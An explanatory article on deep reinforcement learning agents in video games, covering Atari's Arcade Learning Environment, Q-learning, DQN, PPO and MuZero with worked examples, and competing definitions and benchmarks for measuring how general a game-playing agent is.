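# Deep reinforcement learning in video games as a test of general agents

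## How a reinforcement learning agent learns to play a video game

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its later choices to increase its total score. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, which lets the program work from raw input such as screen pixels. Video games became a standard test for such programs after 2013, when researchers at the company DeepMind trained networks to play Atari games. Researchers were interested in high scores, but they also use games to test whether an agent that has learned some tasks can cope with others, which is roughly what they mean by a general agent.

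### Observation, action and reward in Breakout

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. Here the agent is the program that receives observations from a game and chooses actions, and the environment is the game.

One example is Breakout, a game for the 1977 Atari 2600 console. The player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top of the screen. Each brick earns points according to its colour. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, part of the documentation for the software most researchers use, lists five lives and four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. Fire serves the ball, so if an agent never chooses it, the game can stay idle forever and the agent earns no reward.

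*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software of the same name (ALE), built on top of an Atari emulator. ALE sends the agent a frame of 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours. The agent returns one of at most 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with the button up or down. The emulator then runs the game forward, ALE computes the reward, which is usually the change in score since the last frame, and the loop repeats.

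The Atari console draws 60 frames a second, and an agent gains little from choosing a new action at each one. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) had their agent choose on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, while the emulator repeated the last action in between. This let the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. The exception was Space Invaders, where the agent chose on every third frame because the game's lasers blink and were invisible at every fourth.

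An episode is one play of the game from start to finish. In Breakout, an episode ends when the player loses the last life. ALE can also end an episode after a set number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues needed this limit for games such as Tennis, where an agent could prolong play indefinitely by never serving.

Atari games have no real randomness, so the same button presses produce the same game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, an agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Current versions of ALE guard against this with "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance of repeating the previous action regardless of the agent's new choice. This was the highest rate at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*.

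### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a rule giving the reward $r$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

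The state is everything that determines what the game does next, and the observation is the part the agent receives. In Breakout, the two differ because a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. This is a mild case of partial observability, in which the current observation does not reveal the whole state. To deal with it, Mnih and colleagues formally treated the entire sequence of screens and actions so far as the state, but in practice they gave the network the last four frames.

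A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. The aim of learning is a policy with a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Atari researchers commonly use 0.99. At that value, a point scored 100 choices from now, a little under seven seconds of play, counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37 of a point scored immediately. A point scored half a minute from now counts for about 0.01. The discount factor therefore puts a soft limit on how far ahead the agent has reason to plan.

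The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from $s$ onward if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ after that. The highest action value that any policy can achieve is $Q^*(s,a)$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could maximize its expected return by picking the action with the largest value in every state.

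### Q-learning, with one update worked through

Q-learning is a way of estimating $Q^*$ from play. Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, traces it to the doctoral thesis of Christopher Watkins, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The method rests on a simple property of the return, which splits into the reward of this step and the discounted return from the next: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. If the agent plays as well as possible from the next state onward, the second part is worth $\gamma$ times the best action value available there. Averaging over whatever the game may do gives the Bellman equation:

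$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

The agent does not know $Q^*$, but it has estimates, which may start out arbitrary, and it has just seen one real step of the game. Putting the estimates into the right-hand side yields a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

or simply $y = r$ if the episode ended on that step. The learning rule then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target, with a step size $\alpha$:

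$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose the agent's estimate for moving left in some Breakout state is 2.0. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. In the new state, its estimates are 1.5 for doing nothing, 1.5 for firing, 2.5 for moving right and 1.8 for moving left. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 2.5 = 3.475$. The old estimate was 1.475 below the target, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the new estimate is $2.0 + 0.1 \times 1.475 = 2.1475$.

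The reward for the brick also gradually changes the estimated values of earlier moves. Suppose moving left was the best action in that state, and the agent had reached the state by moving right, with no reward. The next time it makes that earlier move, the target is $0.99 \times 2.1475$, or about 2.13, instead of the 1.98 it would have been before the update. Over many repetitions, credit for the brick spreads back to the moves that put the paddle in the right place. This process needs some reward to start from, so when the reward is zero at almost every step (a sparse reward), there may be no credit to pass back.

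An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never discover that another was better. Agents therefore commonly use an $\epsilon$-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the one with the highest estimate otherwise. Q-learning is called off-policy because the maximum in its target lets it estimate the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to $Q^*$, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each value separately.

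### What the deep Q-network added

An agent playing Atari games cannot store each value separately. The console has only 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, but that memory can hold $2^{1024}$ different patterns, a number with 309 digits. The agent will rarely encounter the same state twice, so it needs a function that generalizes from one state to similar ones.

A neural network is an obvious candidate, but it was not a popular one in 2013. The backgammon program TD-Gammon had reached superhuman play with a small network about twenty years earlier, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning with a non-linear network could diverge, meaning that its estimates could keep growing instead of settling. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that people in the field widely thought neural networks were too slow and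 too inaccurate for games, and that many master's theses had confirmed this.

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, stacks the last four, and passes them through a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the image, so that a pattern it has learned to detect in one place, a ball for instance, also registers in another. The network has one output per action and so produces all the action values in a single pass. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target:

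$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right]$$

This is the earlier update in another form, with the difference that changing the weights for one state shifts the estimates for others too.

Two further techniques keep the training stable. The first is experience replay. The agent stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state in a memory that holds the most recent million, and the algorithm trains on small batches drawn from it at random. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would learn from a very unrepresentative sample. Mnih and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can follow. If moving left has the highest estimated value, the incoming data comes mostly from the left of the screen. When the estimates change to favor moving right, the data shifts to the right as well, and the weights may get stuck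 or diverge. Drawing at random from a long memory reduces this risk because it averages over many past versions of the policy. It also lets the algorithm reuse each step. In the settings that later became standard, the algorithm draws 32 records for every four steps of play, so it uses each record about eight times on average.

The other ingredient arrived with the 2015 version of DQN, published in *Nature*, which played 49 games at a level its makers compared to a professional games tester's. In 2013 the algorithm computed the target with the same weights it was adjusting, so every correction to the estimate also moved the target. The 2015 version computes the target with a second copy of the network, the target network, whose weights $\theta^-$ stay frozen and catch up with the main network only every 10,000 steps:

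$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Scores run on very different scales from game to game, so during training Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but it also changed the task, because a Breakout agent trained this way gets the same reward for every brick, however many points the brick is worth.

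Taking the maximum in the target tends to make value estimates too high, because the largest of several noisy estimates is more likely than not to be an overestimate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed that if all actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum over $m$ actions is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. That is 0.6 for the four actions of Breakout and 0.89 for the full set of 18. They found overestimates in all 49 games they tested, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the agent's score fell just as its value estimates began to rise sharply. Their method, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value, so an overestimate in one network is less likely to affect both steps.

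### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, whereas Q-learning derives it from values. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. After a period of play, the algorithm makes the actions that turned out well more likely and the others less likely.

What counts as "well" needs some care. Breakout has no negative scores, so an algorithm that reinforced every action followed by a positive return would reinforce nearly everything. The usual measure is the advantage $\hat{A}$, an estimate of how much better the action did than the average to be expected from that state. Actor-critic methods train two things side by side for this purpose: the policy (the actor) and an estimate of the state value $V(s)$ (the critic). The simplest advantage estimate looks one step ahead:

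$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic estimates a value of 2.3 for the current state and 2.4 for the next, and the agent receives a reward of 1, then $\delta = 1 + 2.376 - 2.3 = 1.076$, and the action becomes more likely. In practice, the estimate usually also includes $\delta$ from later steps, with smaller weights for steps further ahead.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI, is the best-known method of this family. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular algorithms that learn on-policy, that is, from data the current policy has just produced. Fresh data is expensive, so one would like to take several training steps on each batch. With the plain method, Schulman and colleagues found, this often changes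 the policy so much that it wrecks it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the new probability of an action and the probability it had when the agent took it, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a small margin such as 0.2 and "clip" holds the ratio within that margin of 1.

Suppose the agent moved left with probability 0.25 and the advantage was +2. Raising the probability to 0.30 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.35 would give 2.8 without the clip, but the minimum stays at 2.4, so this sample gives no incentive to go further. The clip limits only changes that improve the objective. If the advantage was −2 and the probability has drifted up to 0.35, the minimum is the unclipped −2.8, and the full penalty pushes the probability back down.

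Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average was 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it, negative because the unclipped version did far worse than random play on one task. For Atari, they ran eight copies of the game at once for 128 steps each, trained on the resulting 1,024 steps three times, then discarded them and started again. PPO learned quickly, with the best score of three algorithms in 30 of 49 games when averaged over the whole of training. By the end of training, however, ACER, an actor-critic method that, unlike PPO, keeps a replay memory, led in 28 games.

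### Learning with and without a model of the game

DQN and PPO are model-free, meaning they learn which actions lead to more reward without predicting the next screen. A model-based agent has a forward model, a simulator it can query to predict the result of an action before taking it.

ALE can supply a perfect model of the game, because it can save the emulator's state and restore it later. An agent can try out a line of play, rewind, and try another, but it can't try them all. With 18 actions and 60 frames a second, searching one second ahead in full would take about $10^{75}$ simulation steps. When Bellemare and colleagues searched every branch, even a generous limit on computation let the agent look only about a third of a second ahead. A more selective search called UCT, which concentrates its simulations on promising branches, scored 290,700 in Asterix, where the best of their learning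 agents scored 987. In 49 of 55 games, at least one of the two search methods beat every learning agent and every simple baseline, though the learning agents predate DQN and were weak. The search methods needed about 15 seconds of computing for each twelfth of a second of play.

An agent can also learn its model from experience, as DeepMind's MuZero did. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) note in *From Atari to EVE Online* that MuZero learned to play without knowing the rules. A learned model is never quite right, and its errors add up over a long plan, so these agents generally plan again after every move or two. The kind of agent matters a good deal when comparing results, because an agent that can rewind the game faces a different problem from one that can't undo its mistakes.

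### Why researchers chose games, and how they compare scores

Video games appealed to researchers partly because emulators run them quickly. ALE can run a game at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times faster than the console. DQN's later training runs used 200 million frames per game, which would take a human more than five weeks of uninterrupted play but takes the emulator a little over nine hours. The whole run took about a week, most of it spent on the network's computations. Games also have a built-in score, so researchers don't have to label the data or design a reward.

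Bellemare and colleagues also argued that, to avoid bias, a fair test of general competence needs tasks that are varied, resemble problems an agent might meet in practice, and were made by someone other than the experimenter. Atari's designers made over 500 games for human customers, without learning algorithms in mind. Because people play these games too, researchers can compare an agent's score with a human's.

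The comparison needs a common scale, since 400 points is a great deal in Breakout and next to nothing in Ms. Pac-Man. The usual one is the human-normalised score, on which random play is 0 and a reference human is 1, or 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Van Hasselt and colleagues list Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human player and 401.2 for DQN. DQN's normalised score is $(401.2 - 1.7)/(31.8 - 1.7) = 399.5/30.1$, or about 13.3, usually written as 1,327%.

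A percentage like that depends as much on the gap between the human and random scores as on the agent. In Boxing the human scored 4.3 and random play 0.1, so each extra point is worth 24 percentage points, and DQN's score of 71.8 becomes 1,708%. A few such games can greatly raise the average. Over the 49 games, DQN's mean was 241% and its median 93.5%, which is why careful researchers report the median as well. Test conditions also matter, and in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) were already concerned about how widely these conditions varied between research groups.

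The human reference score is the least reliable part of the formula. Bellemare and colleagues pointed out that people often play without trying to maximise the score, and that they bring knowledge from outside the game which no agent starts with. The human player also differs from paper to paper. In Pong, the expert whom Mnih and colleagues tested in 2013 lost by 3 points after about two hours of practice, while the human in the later tables won by 9.3. DQN won by 20 points in the 2013 results and by 18.9 in the later ones. Its normalised score is 232% with the first human and 132% with the second, and almost all of that drop comes from the change of human player.

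## What it means for a game-playing agent to be general

The 2015 version of DQN played 49 games, using the same algorithm and settings to train a separate network from scratch for each one. This is one sense of "general", but researchers also use the word for several other achievements, so the number of games played isn't enough to tell which sense they mean.

### Four different claims

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, sort game-playing agents by what carries over from one game to the next. Their survey suggests four claims worth keeping apart:

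- One algorithm, with fixed settings, learns many games one at a time. DreamerV3, an agent that learns its own forward model, did this on more than 150 tasks.
- A trained agent copes with new levels or altered versions of its game. Procgen, a suite of 16 games with computer-generated levels, tests for this.
- One network, with one set of weights, plays many games, as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 does.
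- An agent plays, or quickly learns, a game it has never met. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, tests for this.

It is easy to build an agent that has everything on this list except the last item. Suppose a team trains a separate DQN network on each of Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, using the same settings, and varies the speeds and layouts enough that each network also copes with variations it has not seen. The team then joins the three networks into one, adding a small part that recognises the game from its opening screen and switches control to the matching section. The combined agent has a single set of weights and can play three games and many versions of each.

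A team might build an agent from three networks, each trained on a different game, and a part that recognises the game and selects a network. If the team then starts Ms. Pac-Man, none of the networks suits it, so the recognising part selects one that learned to slide a paddle, even though Ms. Pac-Man is a maze game. The team can train a fourth network, but that takes another full training run because nothing the agent learned from the other three games shortens the work.

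Real shared networks are less crude than this, and some of what they learn may well help with a new game, but their makers have to test this on games kept out of training. Even then, as Luo and colleagues point out, how new the game is matters. A new map usually keeps the controls and rules of the old one. A whole new game is a bigger change, but an agent may still succeed through familiar skills, such as finding its way around, without working out any unfamiliar rules.

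### Training tasks, test tasks and the gap between them

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give these claims a common notation by adding a context $c$ to the Markov decision process. The context identifies the task, and might be the random seed that generates a level, a difficulty setting or, if all the games share one set of buttons, the game itself. It stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes.

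Let $p(c)$ be a probability distribution over all the tasks of interest. The experimenter picks a training set $C_{\text{train}}$, on which the agent may practise, and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$. If $V^\pi(c)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from the start of task $c$, its average performance on a set $C$ is

$$J(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid c \in C)}\left[\,V^\pi(c)\,\right]$$

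and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two sets:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

In Procgen, the training set is usually 200 levels of a game and the test set is every level the generator can make.

An agent can have a small gap between training and test scores and still play badly. Suppose agent A averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on new ones, while agent B averages 5 and 4.5. B's gap is only 0.5, compared with 3 for A, but A plays the new levels better. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero. The gap can also mislead when the test levels are easier than the training levels, or when the two sets use different scoring scales. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their test performance, with the gap as a supplement. They still consider the gap useful where predictability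 matters, since B's training scores are a better guide than A's to later performance.

The notation shows how three of the claims differ:

| Claim | Training set | Test set | Practice on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New levels or versions | some levels of one game | other levels of that game | none |
| One network, many games | many games | the same games | full training |
| New games | one or more games | games outside the training set | none, or a fixed amount |

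When one network plays many games, its training and test sets are identical, so the gap between training and test performance is zero by definition and therefore uninformative. The claim about one algorithm doesn't fit the table because the algorithm produces a separate policy for each task.

In zero-shot testing, Kirk and colleagues allow the agent no training on the test tasks and no data from them. But they let the policy use everything it has observed so far in the episode, so an agent with a memory can work out how a new level behaves while its weights stay fixed.

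A strict zero-shot test on a new game may be impossible to pass. Two games might look the same, except that touching a red object earns a point in one and takes the player's only life in the other. Nobody could tell them apart before touching something red. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that one can always construct test tasks for which training is no help, so every result depends on some assumption about how the training and test tasks resemble each other.

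The alternative is to test after limited practice. Let $\pi_{c,n}$ be the agent's policy after $n$ steps of practice on test task $c$. The score is then

$$J_n = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid c \in C_{\text{test}})}\left[\,V^{\pi_{c,n}}(c)\,\right]$$

and $n = 0$ gives the zero-shot case. A tester can fix $n$ and compare scores, or fix a score and compare how much practice each agent needs to reach it. Without a limit on $n$, "learns a new game" shrinks back to the claim about one algorithm.

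### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

This notation leaves open which tasks belong in the set and how much each should count. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the most sweeping answer, which was to include every environment a computer could simulate. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a sum:

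$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game together with its scoring rule, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments. $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in $\mu$. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so that environments with large scores don't dominate the others. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest description is 10 bits gets a weight of $1/1024$, and one whose shortest description is 20 bits gets about a millionth.

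The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but continues with 58, and it would be odd to bet on that. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

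Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low $\Upsilon$ because it is superb in one environment, which has a small weight, and useless almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic $\epsilon$-greedy learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn simple regularities in a huge number of environments, so it scores higher than Deep Blue.

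Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The formula also ignores computing time, so an agent that needs a thousand years per move scores as well as one that makes the same moves instantly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

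### Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber's sample of games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed to make the measure usable by restricting it to games and testing on a sample. Their plan relies on a game description language, a notation for rules that an interpreter program can turn into a playable game. The tester draws descriptions at random, with simpler games more likely to come up, and averages the agent's results:

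$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|} \sum_{\mu \in \hat{E}} V_{\mu,T}(\pi)$$

$\hat{E}$ is the sample of games and $T$ is the time the agent gets for each. The weights have disappeared from the formula because the sampling takes care of them, drawing each game with a probability proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$. In place of the incomputable $K$, Schaul and colleagues use

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

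where $l$ is the length of the game's description and $\tau$ is the expected computing time for one episode. If the logarithm is to base 2, a game that takes twice as long to run counts as one bit more complex. The tester can stop after a handful of games or carry on for a more accurate estimate.

The agent splits its time on each game into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. It decides when to switch and can't switch back. Its score is the average reward per completed episode in the evaluation phase. If the tester measured improvement instead, an agent could play badly on purpose at the start. If the tester added up rewards, an agent could collect a large total by playing at random but extremely fast. If practice counted towards the score, agents would have a reason to avoid risky experiments that might teach them something.

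Schaul and colleagues argue that randomly generated games can still be used to rank agents even if most of them are junk, because every agent fails the impossible games and every halfway competent agent solves the trivial ones, so the interesting games determine the ranking.

The choice of language is a harder problem. Describing tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford University's game-playing competition, but only six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. Since each extra bit halves a game's chance of selection, the choice of language largely determines which games the agent will face. In Legg and Hutter's theory, changing the programming language alters $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. The change still matters when descriptions are short, because a difference of ten bits changes a game's weight about a thousandfold. Schaul and colleagues recognised that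 every such language is biased, and suggested running several competitions with different languages.

### Chollet's definition: efficiency in acquiring skill

Both of these measures score an agent on its skill, regardless of how it acquired that skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues against this because developers can give an agent high skill at any known task by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of many situations and treats any new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well, yet it would barely generalise.

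Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. The formula, slightly simplified, is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. $P$ measures how much of a solution the system contained before training, and $E$ measures how much relevant new information it received during training.

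$GD$, the generalisation difficulty, lies between 0 and 1. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the test, $S_{\text{train}}$ the shortest one that performs optimally in training, and $A_0$ the system before training. With $H$ for the length of the shortest program that produces something,

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{H(S)}$$

$GD$ is the share of the solution that neither the training tasks nor the developers supplied. Suppose $GD$ is 0.5 for some game and the first factor, $\omega_T\theta_T$, is 1. Two systems start with the same prior knowledge, $P = 0.1$, and both always reach the required level. The first needs experience $E = 0.9$ and contributes $0.5/1.0 = 0.5$. The second needs $E = 1.9$, because it has to see much of the information more than once, and contributes $0.5/2.0 = 0.25$.

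A system with a built-in solution has a $GD$ close to 0 and so scores almost nothing on Chollet's measure, but it could do very well on Legg and Hutter's. Chollet also thinks it makes no sense to define intelligence over all possible environments, as Legg and Hutter do. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which is broad but would be no use on Venus. On his view, a tester has to specify a range of tasks, and for comparisons with people it should be the range that people can handle.

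Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be computed, because $H$ is another name for Kolmogorov complexity. Its main use is in designing tests. It also may not capture everything people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition.

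### Are games a good test of generality?

The case for using games to test generality is that the games people make for each other draw on many different abilities, no narrow trick succeeds at all of them, and their scores are objective. If all three claims are true, the range of games an agent can play well should measure how general it is.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GAMESTORE* that people invent games partly as practice for life, so the world's games together teach skills that range from planning a war to reading other players' intentions. Their ideal test would cover every game that people could invent and enjoy, and would compare machines with people who had played the same amount.

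Any real test uses a small and probably biased selection of games. Ying and colleagues started with about 7,500 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, and ended up with 100 simplified remakes. They kept games that work with a keyboard, make sense within a few minutes and need little specialist knowledge, which rules out poker and anything with a long story. They admit that their sample covers only a small part of the full range of games, and they plan to keep adding more. Sampling at random from a game description language would avoid hand-picking, but most of the resulting games would be ones nobody wants to play. Somebody has to choose in either case, so Chollet's advice to declare the range seems right. A good result then supports a claim about games of that kind.

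Chollet's lookup table challenges the second premise. Even if no single trick wins every game, an agent can learn a separate trick for each, like the three joined networks above. A machine may not need to plan in a game where people do, as chess showed. OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, beat top human players. But within days of the public getting access to it, much weaker players found reliable ways to beat it. Adding games to the list doesn't help if the developers know the list, because they can prepare for each game.

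The best way to test generality is to keep the test games secret and measure how much practice the agent needs. Chollet suggests that an independent referee take a game the agent has mastered and create variants with new rules, unknown to both the agent and its developers. The score would depend on how much experience the agent needs to reach a set level on each variant. This is stricter than testing on new levels, since developers who have the level generator can produce as much training data as they like. AI GameStore partly follows this approach by keeping 90 of its 100 games private. People and models played each game for two minutes, although the game paused every second to give the models time to choose their actions. In early 2026, the best of seven models reached 8.5% of the median human score, on a geometric average over all the games. Newer models have since replaced all seven,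 so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison also doesn't control for prior knowledge, since the human players had a lifetime of experience and the models had been trained on much of the internet.

As for the third premise, two testers will read the same score off the screen, but the game's designer decided what earns points. An agent that maximises a number it receives has not shown that it can work out what is worth doing. Legg and Hutter answer that a tester has to convey the goal somehow, and that reward is the most flexible way to do it without assuming that the agent understands language. A trainer can likewise use a dog's desire for treats to teach it many different tricks, and the dog still has to discover what earns them. This is a good defence of using reward to measure competence, but it doesn't extend to choosing goals, which a game that displays its score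 at every step can't test. Designers can at least make the agent infer what counts as winning, as they do in ARC-AGI-3.

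## One learning algorithm trained separately on each game

Atari games provide most of the evidence that one algorithm with fixed settings can learn many games when trained separately on each. These settings, which people choose before training starts, include the network design and hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

### From 29 of 49 games to all 57

The 2015 DQN study defined human-level play as a human-normalised score of at least 75%, measured against a professional games tester. DQN reached that level in 29 of 49 games. It scored highest in Video Pinball, at about 2,500%, and lowest in Montezuma's Revenge, at 0%. It also scored below 10% in Private Eye, Gravitar, Frostbite and Asteroids. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the team switched off experience replay.

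Using the same settings for every game is good evidence of generality only if nobody chose them to suit those games. Bellemare and colleagues picked their settings using five training games and then tested on the rest. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers followed this practice inconsistently. Some chose settings based on results from the whole collection of games, and others tuned them for each game separately.

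Scores rose quickly after 2015. Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN, reached a median human-normalised score of 231% after 200 million frames per game. In 2019, R2D2, which added memory and played many copies of the game in parallel, reached 1,921% after 37.5 billion frames, or about 20 years of play. By 2020, agents had achieved superhuman scores in all the Atari games (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). This milestone is usually credited to DeepMind's Agent57, which was tested on 57 games.

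### How MuZero plans with a learned model

Before Agent57, the highest median belonged to MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe. MuZero's model does not predict the next screen. It predicts only what a planner needs, namely rewards, values and promising actions. It has three parts:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

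The first function, $h$, turns recent observations (in Atari, the last 32 frames and actions) into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second, $g$, takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third, $f$, returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value.

Before each choice of action in an Atari game, MuZero runs 50 simulations, which together build a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts at $s^0$ and works down the tree, at every point taking the action with the largest value of

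$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + 1.25\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the action's average value in the simulations so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability that $f$ gave the action, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions. (The full formula has another term, which is negligible in a search this short.)

Suppose there are two actions and the search has tried left 12 times and right 4 times. Left has $\bar{Q} = 0.6$ and $P = 0.6$, so its total is $0.6 + 1.25 \times 0.6 \times 4/13$, or about 0.83. Right has $\bar{Q} = 0.5$ and $P = 0.4$, so its total is $0.5 + 1.25 \times 0.4 \times 4/5$, or 0.9. Right has the higher total because the search has tried it less, so the next simulation tries right even though left looks better so far.

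When a simulation reaches an untried action, it calls $g$ and $f$ once and adds the new state to the tree. It then passes the predicted rewards and the new state's value back up the path, updating the averages. After 50 simulations, MuZero picks its real action according to how often the search tried each one. If the counts are 40 for left and 10 for right, it moves left with probability 0.8 early in training. Later in training, it raises the counts to the fourth power, which increases that probability to 0.996.

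To train the model, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds $g$ the five actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the rewards that followed (plus a later search's estimate of the remainder), and the predicted action probabilities with those the search produced. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the network learns from slightly better action choices than its own.

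MuZero reached a median human-normalised score of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999% over 57 games. Training on each game took 12 hours on 40 of Google's specialised chips and used 20 billion frames, equivalent to more than ten years of play. A variant that repeatedly returned to old positions and searched them with the latest network reached a median of 731% from 200 million frames per game. The main version still scored below the human reference in six games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero.

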